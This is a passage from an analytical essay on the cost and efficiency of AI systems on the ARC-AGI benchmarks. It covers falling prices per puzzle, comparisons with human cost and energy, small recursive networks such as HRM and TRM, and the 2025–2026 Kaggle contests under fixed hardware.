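| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Published figures were rounder. In April 2025, BusinessGhana reprinted a TechCrunch story reporting that the estimate for the expensive setting had risen from about $3,000 to perhaps $30,000. Chollet and colleagues gave $20,000 in their ARC-AGI-2 paper. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that the o1-pro price was "still a proxy".

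The tokens and computation stayed the same throughout, but the fall in cost to GPT-5.2 Pro would be about 290-fold at the first price and 2,900-fold at the second. ARC Prize's table still seems to mix the prices. It lists the six-attempt run on public puzzles at $167 per puzzle, which matches o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, it would be $22.

Even a real list price can fall without any change in the model. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, medium effort cost $2.52 per puzzle. OpenAI then cut o3's price by 80%, and by June ARC Prize listed high effort, which normally uses more tokens, at $0.83.

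### What can make a puzzle cheaper

The cost of a puzzle is a product of five quantities:

cost = attempts × tokens per attempt × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

Each has its own causes:

- Attempts fall when a developer samples fewer answers in parallel.
- Tokens per attempt fall when better training leads a model to the answer sooner. Practice on similar puzzles can have the same effect.
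- Operations per token fall when developers use smaller models, often distilled from larger ones, or mixture-of-experts designs.
- Hardware cost per operation falls with cheaper chips, or when a company keeps its chips busier.
- The markup falls when competition forces companies to accept lower margins.

A model's design can greatly reduce the computation needed for each token. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). By the rule of two operations per parameter, each token takes about 82 billion operations, compared with nearly two trillion if the model used all its parameters.

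Token counts help explain the 390-fold fall. With 1,024 attempts, o3-preview wrote 57 million tokens per puzzle. If GPT-5.2 Pro had used that many for $11.64, its price would have been 20 cents per million, which is implausibly low for a premium model. Almost a year later, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper current model, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that price, $11.64 buys only about 1.2 million tokens, roughly 1/49 of o3-preview's total. Fewer tokens therefore account for at least a 49-fold fall in cost, leaving at most an eightfold fall from cheaper tokens.

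### Fewer attempts, or a model that needs fewer

Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold fall in cost per task to reduced parallelism, meaning fewer attempts per puzzle. They call this "engineering optimization" and contrast it with algorithmic progress towards human-like efficiency. ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two settings, so we can check how much of the fall could come from fewer attempts alone.

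| System | Cost per puzzle | Fall from the row above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | $4,560 | | 87.5% |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | $27 | 170-fold | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $11.64 | 2.3-fold | 90.5% |

Cutting the number of attempts accounts for 86% of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, but it lowers the score by nearly 12 points. OpenAI needed a better model to reach 90.5% at a similar cost.

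The survey is therefore right about where the money went, but wrong to attribute the saving to engineering alone. Running many attempts in parallel had compensated for a model that often failed on a single try, and a stronger model made most of those attempts unnecessary.

A comparison of GPT-5.2 Pro with o3-preview's cheaper setting should also account for GPT-5.2 Pro's 14.8-point lead in accuracy. Across about ten systems with published costs, Vahdati and colleagues find that accuracy rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, the extra accuracy is equivalent to a factor of about ten in cost, which raises the improvement over the cheaper setting from 2.3-fold to about 22-fold. At o3-preview's own rate of about five points, the improvement would be roughly 1,500-fold. Neither trend can continue up to 100% accuracy, so the range is only a rough guide.

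### How the starting point sets the rate

To turn a fall over some number of months into an annual rate, one raises it to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. Different pairs of systems on ARC-AGI-1 give very different rates:

| Start | End | Fall | Months | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts (87.5%, $4,560) | GPT-5.2 Pro (90.5%, $11.64) | 390-fold | 12 | 390-fold |
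| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts (87.5%, $4,560) | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort (88.0%, $0.67) | 6,800-fold | about 18 | about 360-fold |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts (75.7%, old estimate of $200) | Inkling (79.5%, $0.30) | 670-fold | 19 | 60-fold |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts (75.7%, current estimate of $27) | Inkling (79.5%, $0.30) | 90-fold | 19 | 17-fold |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts (75.7%, current estimate of $27) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview (84.7%, $0.17) | 160-fold | at most 14 | at least 75-fold |

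The two rows that start from six attempts and end with Inkling differ only in the price ARC Prize assigned to o3-preview's tokens. The 60-fold annual rate depends on the $200 estimate, which ARC Prize has since replaced. ARC Prize's results page confirms Inkling's score of 79.5% in July 2026 but lists no costs, so the $0.30 figure is less certain.

The figure is at least plausible. Vals AI's *Inkling* lists the model at $4.05 per million output tokens, so $0.30 would buy at most 74,000 tokens per puzzle. o3-preview generated about 335,000 over six attempts. If both numbers are right, the price per token fell about 20-fold and the number of tokens about 4.5-fold. Most of this fall in cost came from cheaper tokens, whereas the 390-fold fall came mainly from generating fewer tokens.

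Inkling is also a poor end point because, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had already scored higher at a lower price by February 2026.

A measured fall in cost can come entirely from an overpriced starting point, without any progress. In June 2025 ARC Prize listed o3-pro at 59.3% for $4.16 per puzzle and the ordinary o3, at high effort, at 60.8% for $0.50. That is an eightfold difference in cost between models on sale at the same time. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 in December 2025, and about six months later ARC Prize reported 62.2% at $1.68 for Opus 4.8 at low effort. The later cost was about a ninth of GPT-5.2 Pro's, but only slightly less than the $1.90 at which another version of GPT-5.2 had already scored 52.9%. A fair comparison uses the cheapest system that reached a given score at each date.

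Another way to read the same data is to hold the price roughly fixed and compare scores. In June 2025, about $0.50 per puzzle was enough to score 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1. That August, GPT-5 scored 65.7% for about the same price, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. By about June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% for $0.67. Progress looks slower when measured by score than by falling cost because scores can't exceed 100%.

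### Prices for a fixed level of ability

Broader studies avoid relying on a single pair of systems. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest prices on offer, then fitted

log(price of running the test) = b₀ + b₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ × time

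The last coefficient, b₂, is the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score. The main analysis left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. For the remaining models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. With every model included, the fall was a little over half as large.

The team split the fall into three factors:

fall in price = gain from hardware × gain from algorithms × effect of competition

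Anyone with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition tends to keep margins low, and the model's price should mostly follow technical progress. Suppose prices fall 6-fold for closed models and 4.2-fold for open ones, while hardware prices fall 1.4-fold. Competition then accounts for a factor of about 1.4 (6 / 4.2) in the closed-model price decline, and algorithms account for a factor of 3 (4.2 / 1.4).

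With the real data, Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that algorithms contribute about 3-fold a year, more than either hardware or competition. That is close to several estimates for training algorithms. "Algorithms" is a broad category here that includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. It would also include any fall in the margins of companies that host open models. Still, the split is evidence against the idea that costs fall mainly because computation gets cheaper.

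The rate also depends on how hard the fixed target is. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. Prices appear to fall fastest soon after models first reach a level of performance. This may explain why the ARC-AGI-1 rates are so high, since o3-preview's scores were records when ARC Prize measured them.

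An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 a small model, Phi 4, beat its score at $0.12. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. The published rate is higher because it comes from a fitted line that starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

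Epoch AI also measured the price per token, which misses any change in how many tokens a model uses. If a new reasoning model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many, its answers cost five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower, along with covering a later period and many more models. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a newer Epoch AI update and gives the same range as the Gundlach study, so it may not be an independent estimate.

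Two other measurements differ widely. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* finds that the cost of reaching a given score on two coding tests halves about every two months, or 64-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by price tier and finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The models in each tier also improve, so buyers get more for the lower price.

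| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Du | A token from a mid-tier model | 1.6-fold |
| Du | A token from an economy model | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | A token from a model of fixed ability | 9- to 900-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | A coding task at a fixed score | 64-fold |

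Altman's rule that costs fall tenfold each year is at the top of the range Gundlach and colleagues found, so the scaling camp's expectation about costs has been reasonably accurate.

Prices were still falling quickly in late 2026. Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched it on Artificial Analysis's combined index at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list price per token is a fifth of Astra's original price, which accounts for most of the saving. The rest probably came from using fewer tokens or from lower charges for re-reading earlier text. Sol is smaller than Astra, the previous flagship, but the comparison does not show whether OpenAI distilled it from a larger model.

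### The bill for the best result

Amodei expected the best models to stay expensive while any fixed level of ability got cheaper. The cost of the best available result can even rise. If the cost of any given score falls tenfold in a year, but the new record score costs 30 times as much as the old record does at the new prices, then the best result costs three times as much as it did a year earlier.

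Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern. The cost of running the leading models on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, which they attribute to larger models and longer reasoning. To see how much of the progress depended on this spending, they measured how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the calculation with the cost of the test held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast at a fixed cost. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without directly raising the cost of each answer.

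The calculation shows that progress is associated with higher spending, but it doesn't establish that the spending caused the progress. Companies may use their best methods in their most expensive models, in which case some of the progress linked to higher spending came from those methods.

The cost of setting an ARC-AGI record fell and then rose again. Running o3-preview on 100 semi-private puzzles with 1,024 attempts would have cost $456,000 at o3-pro's price. When Gemini 3 Deep Think set a record of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, the 120 puzzles cost about $1,600. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the 55 ARC-AGI-3 games then cost about $18,800. Part of that increase came from the foundation's move from small puzzles to long games.

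### What people cost

Estimates of what a person costs per puzzle differ more than 50-fold:

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|
| One to two minutes at the median wage | $0.30–0.60 |
| 2.7 minutes at $30 an hour | $1.35 |
| ARC Prize's payment for each solved puzzle | $5 |
| Payment including the attendance fee | $17 |

Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* explains that the $17 per puzzle combines the $5 reward with a share of the $115–150 fee for attending. Most of the $17 comes from the attendance fee. For a tester who solved ten puzzles and received $115 for attending, the fee would add $11.50 to the $5 reward for each puzzle, for a total of $16.50.

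Whether AI or people cost less depends on which estimate of human cost is used. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares GPT-5.2's cost of $1.90 per task with what ARC Prize paid its testers and concludes that AI has overtaken people on cost. Vahdati and colleagues use the lowest human estimate and conclude that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance. GPT-5.2 costs 11% of the highest human estimate but three to six times the lowest.

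The survey concludes that no AI system approaches human cost-efficiency, but one of its own results shows that this was already out of date. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost $0.17 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, less than the lowest estimate of the human cost. It scored 84.7%, well above the 64% that crowd-workers averaged on the public evaluation puzzles, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

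AI list prices cover more than computation, so the closest human equivalent is what a buyer would pay a person to do the work. For a single puzzle, that may be closer to $5 than $0.30, since few people would accept a two-minute job at an ordinary hourly rate. A buyer with thousands of puzzles could hire someone for a week and pay close to that rate. By that standard, AI went from far more expensive than people to roughly competitive on both sets of puzzles within about a year.

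### Dollars, tokens, operations and energy

Two systems with the same score can rank differently on each measure of efficiency. Here is an invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 40 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokens per puzzle | 50,000 | **10,000** |
| Operations per puzzle | **4 × 10^15** | 6 × 10^15 |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $15 |
| Dollars per puzzle | **$0.10** | $0.15 |
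| Operations per joule | 5 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Energy per puzzle | 8,000 joules | **6,000 joules** |

Which model is more efficient depends on the measure. Model A uses fewer operations and costs less, while Model B produces less text and, because it runs on newer chips, uses less energy.

Rankings by cost and by output tokens also differ in practice. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered the best scores for their cost. When it counted output tokens instead, Meta's models dropped out of the leading group. Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task, so a model evidently doesn't need to give short answers to have a low cost per task.

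Tokens and operations are more relevant than dollars to the dispute about intelligence, because prices include profit margins, which are unrelated to how a system reasons. Counting operations also makes the comparison with people less one-sided than it may seem. If Inkling uses 74,000 tokens per puzzle, it performs about 6 × 10^15 operations, which is near the low end of the range that Carlsmith's estimates imply for a person solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The puzzles differ in difficulty, but an open-weight model may already use no more computation than a person while it answers.

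Energy is harder to judge because companies rarely publish it. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a person uses 2,400 joules per puzzle, or 20 watts for two minutes, and that AI uses six to seven orders of magnitude more. Six orders would be 2.4 billion joules, or about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $67 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company selling answers for $11.64, let alone $0.17, would lose money if each used that much electricity.

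The survey mentions megawatt-scale power, which suggests that it compared one person with a whole data centre, although a data centre serves many users. Prices give a better upper limit on the ratio. If Gemini 3 Flash Preview's entire price of $0.17 per puzzle went on electricity, the model would use 1.7 kilowatt-hours per puzzle, about 2,500 times the human figure. The true ratio must be much lower unless Google sells the model at a loss.

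### How to read an efficiency chart

A few checks catch most of the misleading comparisons above:

1. Match the scores. Compare the cheapest system that reached a given score at one date with the cheapest that reached it later. Starting from o3-pro instead of the ordinary o3 would have added a factor of eight.
2. Match the tasks. With 1,024 attempts, o3-preview cost $4,560 per semi-private puzzle but only $1,900 per public one, at the same price per token.
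3. Match the harness and the number of attempts. A refinement loop can multiply the cost of an unchanged model, as Poetiq's did, while better memory can reduce it, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the games.
4. Ask whether the cost includes training. ARC Prize's figures for commercial models do not. If a model cost $100 million to train and answers ten billion questions, training adds one cent to each answer. If its developer had built it only to solve 120 puzzles, training would add about $830,000 to each. A distilled model's low price also leaves out the cost of the larger model that taught it.
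5. Find out where the dollars come from. A cost may rest on a list price, the price of a similar product or the developer's actual expenses. ARC Prize's leaderboard marks some costs as provisional and leaves out runs of $10,000 or more, so o3-preview's most expensive result does not appear on the chart. Where token counts are available, divide the cost into tokens and price per token before crediting the model with the whole fall.

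## How far small and cheap systems get without large-scale compute

Some researchers avoid uncounted training costs by training tiny networks from scratch on the puzzles. The cost of a run then includes almost all the computation the network has ever used. These networks have reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 36% on ARC-AGI-2. The first one to attract wide attention got most of its score from parts its developers had barely described.

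### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. They trained it on about 1,000 puzzles and reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. They attributed the result to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one handles details.

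HRM works in four stages:

1. Software makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating or flipping the grids or swapping colours, and gives each copy an identification number.
2. The network trains on the demonstration pairs, including those of the test puzzles. It receives an input grid and the number, and learns to produce the output grid.
3. Each answer goes back into the network for improvement, for up to 16 rounds, until a learned stopping signal ends the loop.
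4. At test time the network answers every altered copy of the test input. Software reverses the alterations and submits the most common answers.

HRM never receives a puzzle's demonstrations alongside its test input, so training has to store the rule in the weights, linked to the puzzle's number. The test outputs stay hidden during training, so this isn't cheating, but HRM can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training.

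That August, the ARC Prize Foundation published an analysis of the model, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then ran ablations on the public puzzles to find out which parts mattered.

| Change to HRM | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
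| Allow one round of improvement instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, without 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |
| Make only 30 copies | Falls by about 4 points |

The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore contributed little. Even the five-point gap may exaggerate its value, because ARC Prize had not tuned the ordinary transformer and HRM used more computation. Most of the score came from the improvement loop and from training on the test puzzles' demonstrations. The loop helped mainly during training. A network trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer.

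HRM is still evidence that a small network can do well, but the ablations show that its performance comes from less glamorous parts of the procedure. Without them, HRM would have looked like good evidence that an elegant design can replace scale. ARC Prize noted a similar result in the 2026 contest, where one of three prize-winning programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

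### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More* (2025), Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the hierarchy from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than the much larger HRM.

TRM works with three sets of numbers. The puzzle input, x, stays fixed, y encodes the current answer, and z is a hidden state that serves as scratch space. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the two updates, which in simpler notation are

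z ← f(z, y + x)

y ← f(y, z)

where f is the same small network both times. A run goes as follows:

1. The model starts with an initial answer y and an initial hidden state z.
2. It updates z several times, each time using the input, the current answer and the previous z.
3. It updates y once, using the new z.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 16 rounds of improvement.

Training corrects the model after every round, not just the last, so later rounds can learn to repair earlier mistakes. For example, if an early answer fills the right region but misses a cell at the edge, the next round starts from that answer and can add the cell.

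Repetition gives a shallow network the effect of a deep one. With six updates of z for each update of y, one round would use the two-layer network seven times, and 16 rounds would amount to 224 layers. A network with 224 separate layers would have over a hundred times as many parameters, and could easily memorise a thousand puzzles without learning rules that work on new inputs. To reduce overfitting further, TRM uses a running average of its weights during training, according to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026).

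Researchers still disagree about why the design works. In one test, adding more hidden states lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%, so the split between an answer and a scratch space seems to matter. But *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that the separate answer helps only by giving the network access to earlier steps, which a simple shortcut connection could also do.

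Part of TRM's accuracy again comes from outside the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points compared with a single answer. Like HRM, TRM also relies on an identification number for each puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the correct number. As Jolicoeur-Martineau says, TRM beat large language models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with less than 0.01% of their parameters, but unlike TRM, those models can attempt a puzzle they have never trained on.

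### CompressARC

Liao and Gu took the idea of learning at test time further with CompressARC, which they describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It has 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. It applies the principle of minimum description length directly to that puzzle:

1. For each puzzle, the system creates a new network with random weights.
2. The network turns a set of adjustable random numbers into a guess at every grid in the puzzle, including the missing output.
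3. The system estimates how many bits it would take to specify those numbers and to correct the network's errors on the known grids. It also penalises complicated weights.
4. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the numbers and weights a little at a time to shorten this total.
5. After about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, the system reads off the network's guess for the missing grid.

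The total includes no direct reward for a correct missing grid, because the system doesn't have that grid. The method works when the shortest description of the known grids captures the rule they share, since the same weights then apply that rule to the test input. Gradient descent replaces the search through separate programs, where the result of changing one instruction often doesn't help in choosing the next change.

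CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues report 4% on ARC-AGI-2. That is remarkable for a system that learns from two or three examples, but its architecture, which Liao and Gu call "heavily engineered", is built to treat rotated, flipped or recoloured grids alike. In Chollet's formula, this built-in symmetry counts as prior knowledge.

A tiny network can also need a lot of arithmetic. CompressARC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4070, can perform about 29 trillion operations a second, or up to 3.5 × 10^16 in the 20 minutes spent on a puzzle. That maximum is about six times the estimated number of operations that Inkling, an open-weight model with nearly a trillion parameters, uses to answer an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The card probably ran well below its maximum speed, so the actual difference may have been smaller. CompressARC uses data far more efficiently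 than Inkling, but it doesn't clearly use fewer operations per puzzle unless Inkling's training is also counted.

### Cheaper small systems in 2026

Vakde's small transformer scored 44% on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The whole run, including training, cost 67 cents, or about 0.17 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize's run of HRM had cost $148.50, over 200 times as much, though on different hardware and different puzzles.

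Vakde turns each demonstration into a sequence of tokens, with the input grid followed by the output grid, and trains the transformer to predict the next token. It trains on both the practice and evaluation puzzles, with the test outputs hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned label, much like HRM's identification numbers. The model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to TRM's score, without a hierarchy or TRM's repeated updates. This adds to the evidence that learning from the test puzzles' demonstrations matters more than the choice of network.

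AlexNot, Case and Danger's program with no neural network, solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). It writes small programs, keeps those that compress the demonstrations best, and changes them at random to find better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide these changes. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than an entry in the 2025 contest.

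That comparison has a weakness, because it sets AlexNot's score on public puzzles, which anyone can study while designing a program, against other teams' scores on private ones. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winning system from 2025, and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they take as proof that neural and symbolic methods work better together. But Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, found that the released version of NVARC alone averaged 28.96%, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across identical runs. If Case and Danger used that version, NVARC alone would score at least 31.53% by chance in about one run in eleven. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

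The most impressive small system of 2026 had 76 million parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Faisal reports that its developers trained it from scratch and that it scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles despite its name. That nearly matched the 37.6% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025, had scored on semi-private puzzles a year earlier. The small system was about ten times as large as TRM and scored more than four times as high. How strongly its result supports a claim of sample efficiency depends on how much training data it used. NVARC's developers, for instance, used 3.26 million synthetic and altered samples.

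### The contests under fixed hardware

ARC Prize's annual contests limit everyone to the same hardware, so entrants can't win by buying more compute. In 2025 and 2026, a system had 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on four Nvidia L4 chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Half the puzzles were semi-private and half were private, and scores on the private half determined the prizes.

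| Contest | Test | Best private score | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | 1,430 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 1,455 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 8,466, including the ARC-AGI-3 contest |

Test-time training dominated the first two contests. The ARChitects, who scored 53.5% in 2024, began with a language model they had trained to write grids as text. For each hidden puzzle, their system trained the model a little more on that puzzle's demonstrations and generated several candidate grids. It then rotated and recoloured the puzzle and selected the candidate that the model rated as probable in every version.

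NVARC won in 2025 with a similar method, using a model of up to 4 billion parameters and many more synthetic puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had switched to a model that fills in masked cells in any order and repeatedly revises the grid, which suits pictures better than writing cells one after another. MindsAI, which also relied on test-time training, came third with 12.64%.

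In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, nearly four times NVARC's score, and three other teams also passed the 85% target. The hardware limits were the same, so the cost per puzzle was probably still about $0.20, less than the lowest estimate for a person.

### Fitting a large model on four small chips

Frieder describes a top-ranked system from the 2026 contest that scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight reasoning model. Several copies of the model work on each puzzle as independent agents, writing programs in their own workspaces and testing them on the demonstrations. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

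The model was too large for the hardware. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion parameters, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, while the four chips have 96 gigabytes in total. The team made it fit in three ways:

- Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model, so developers can delete whole experts that puzzle-solving rarely uses.
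- Quantization stores each number less precisely. At three bits per parameter, even the unpruned model would take only 66 gigabytes.
- Distillation from the original model then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The remaining memory holds the agents' notes and unfinished reasoning, so a smaller model also lets more agents work at once. Nguyen and Trinh measured this benefit on the same model, though they give its size as 125 billion parameters. They increased the amount of text the chips could hold in memory from 0.55 million to 1.96 million tokens, mainly by cutting the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 296.

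Time was just as scarce. A smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote about 490 tokens per second on the contest's chips, or 21 million in 12 hours. Some of the hidden puzzles have more than one test input, for a total of about 340. Each input could therefore get about 62,000 tokens, enough for one long attempt but not two. Nguyen and Trinh therefore scheduled a first attempt at every input before any second one, and had the model write a short program to check each answer.

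The scores below are all for the semi-private puzzles under the contest's limits.

| System | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, as released | 4 billion | 28.96% |
| NVARC, with more practice on real puzzles and better scheduling | 4 billion | 33.06% |
| Small model trained from scratch | 76 million | 35.69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before Nguyen and Trinh's improvements | 27 billion | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after them | 27 billion | 44.03% |
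| Flash-Next, Nguyen and Trinh | 125 billion | 56.67% |
| Flash-Next, Frieder | 176 billion | 87.22% |

Good engineering made a large difference. Nguyen and Trinh raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points, and attribute most of the gain to how they ran it rather than to its extra training. Frieder's system then beat theirs by about 30 points with the same base model and chips. More synthetic data did not reliably substitute for good engineering. Nguyen and Trinh generated nearly 96,000 new puzzles from 12,000 rules, but training NVARC on them worked no better than training it on 1,920 real puzzles.

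The same approach worked on games. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard after running for nine hours on a single chip. Its agents tried short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful programs in files. Even at a rental price of $5 an hour, the run would cost $45, whereas GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $18,800 and scored 99.9%.

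### The training compute that the contest leaves out

The best score rose from 24% to 91% in a year on the same four chips, which people can cite as evidence that clever methods can replace scale. Supporters of scaling can answer that entrants could download models other companies had trained, so the four chips did only the last and smallest part of the computation.

A rough calculation shows how large the uncounted part might be. Flash-Next uses about 6 billion parameters for each token. If its developers trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which would be typical for a recent model, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

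6 × (6 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^24 operations

Training Flash-Next would have taken about three times as much computation as training GPT-3. Four L4 chips can perform at most about 2 × 10^19 operations in 12 hours, so the training would have used at least 50,000 times as much computation as the contest run. This estimate excludes the computation used by any larger model whose answers helped to train Flash-Next, and by the distillation and reinforcement learning that Frieder's team did before submitting.

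Counting all of this training computation against 240 puzzles would be unfair, because the model has many other uses and people aren't held to that standard. Carlsmith estimates that the human brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, which adds up to between 8 × 10^21 and 8 × 10^25 operations by age 25. The training estimate for Flash-Next falls inside that range, so the model may have used no more computation than a person, even when learning is included for both.

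The contest did nothing to reduce the 30 trillion tokens of training data, which is far more than anyone reads by the age of 25. The winning scores are therefore strong evidence about the cost of running a system but weak evidence about sample efficiency.

It is also unclear how much of the year's gain came from better open models. Finding out would require running the 2026 methods on the best open models of 2025. Faisal credits the year's results to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but this description is too broad to show whether Chen's winning system also relied on a large pretrained model.

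### ARC Prize's 2025 judgement, a year later

ARC Prize had expected efficiency, unlike accuracy, to require new ideas. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* defines efficient success as scoring 85% on the private puzzles within Kaggle's limits. Four teams met that standard within a year.

They seem to have done this mostly through engineering. Frieder attributes top-ranked performance to "many complementary design, inference and training choices" rather than to any single decisive component. The central method, writing programs and testing them on the demonstrations, was not new. Ryan Greenblatt had used it with GPT-4o in 2024, and Berman and Pang had built refinement loops around similar ideas by 2025. By the foundation's own measure, its judgement about efficiency was wrong.

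The foundation could reply that the new ideas came from the open models, since Qwen's developers may have found better ways to train a reasoning model. But this again risks counting every successful method as a new idea.

The judgement is better supported if efficiency includes everything a system needed in order to learn. Among systems trained from scratch, the highest known score on ARC-AGI-2 is still 35.69%, far below the 85% target and the roughly 53% that an average person scored. But this gap is shrinking too. TRM scored only 8% in October 2025, and its success came from removing parts of an earlier design.

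## Whether AI's results in mathematics contain new ideas

Critics of scaling often conflate the claim that people need new ideas to build better AI with the claim that an AI built mainly by scaling can't produce new ideas of its own. Neither claim implies the other. A company might need a new training method to build a model that only recombines what it has read. A model that differs from earlier ones only in having a bigger training run might still invent something.

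Mathematicians can test the second claim by comparing the methods in proofs that AI systems found in 2026 with those in earlier work. The test is imperfect because the systems are reasoning models and companies have not released some of the strongest, so outsiders can't tell how much of the systems' ability came from scale.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conjecture from the 1970s about graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. It proved that every graph has a set of loops that together run along each line exactly twice, unless some line is the only link between two parts of the graph. No loop can include such a line, because the loop would have no other way back. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces run along every edge exactly twice, because each edge lies between two faces.

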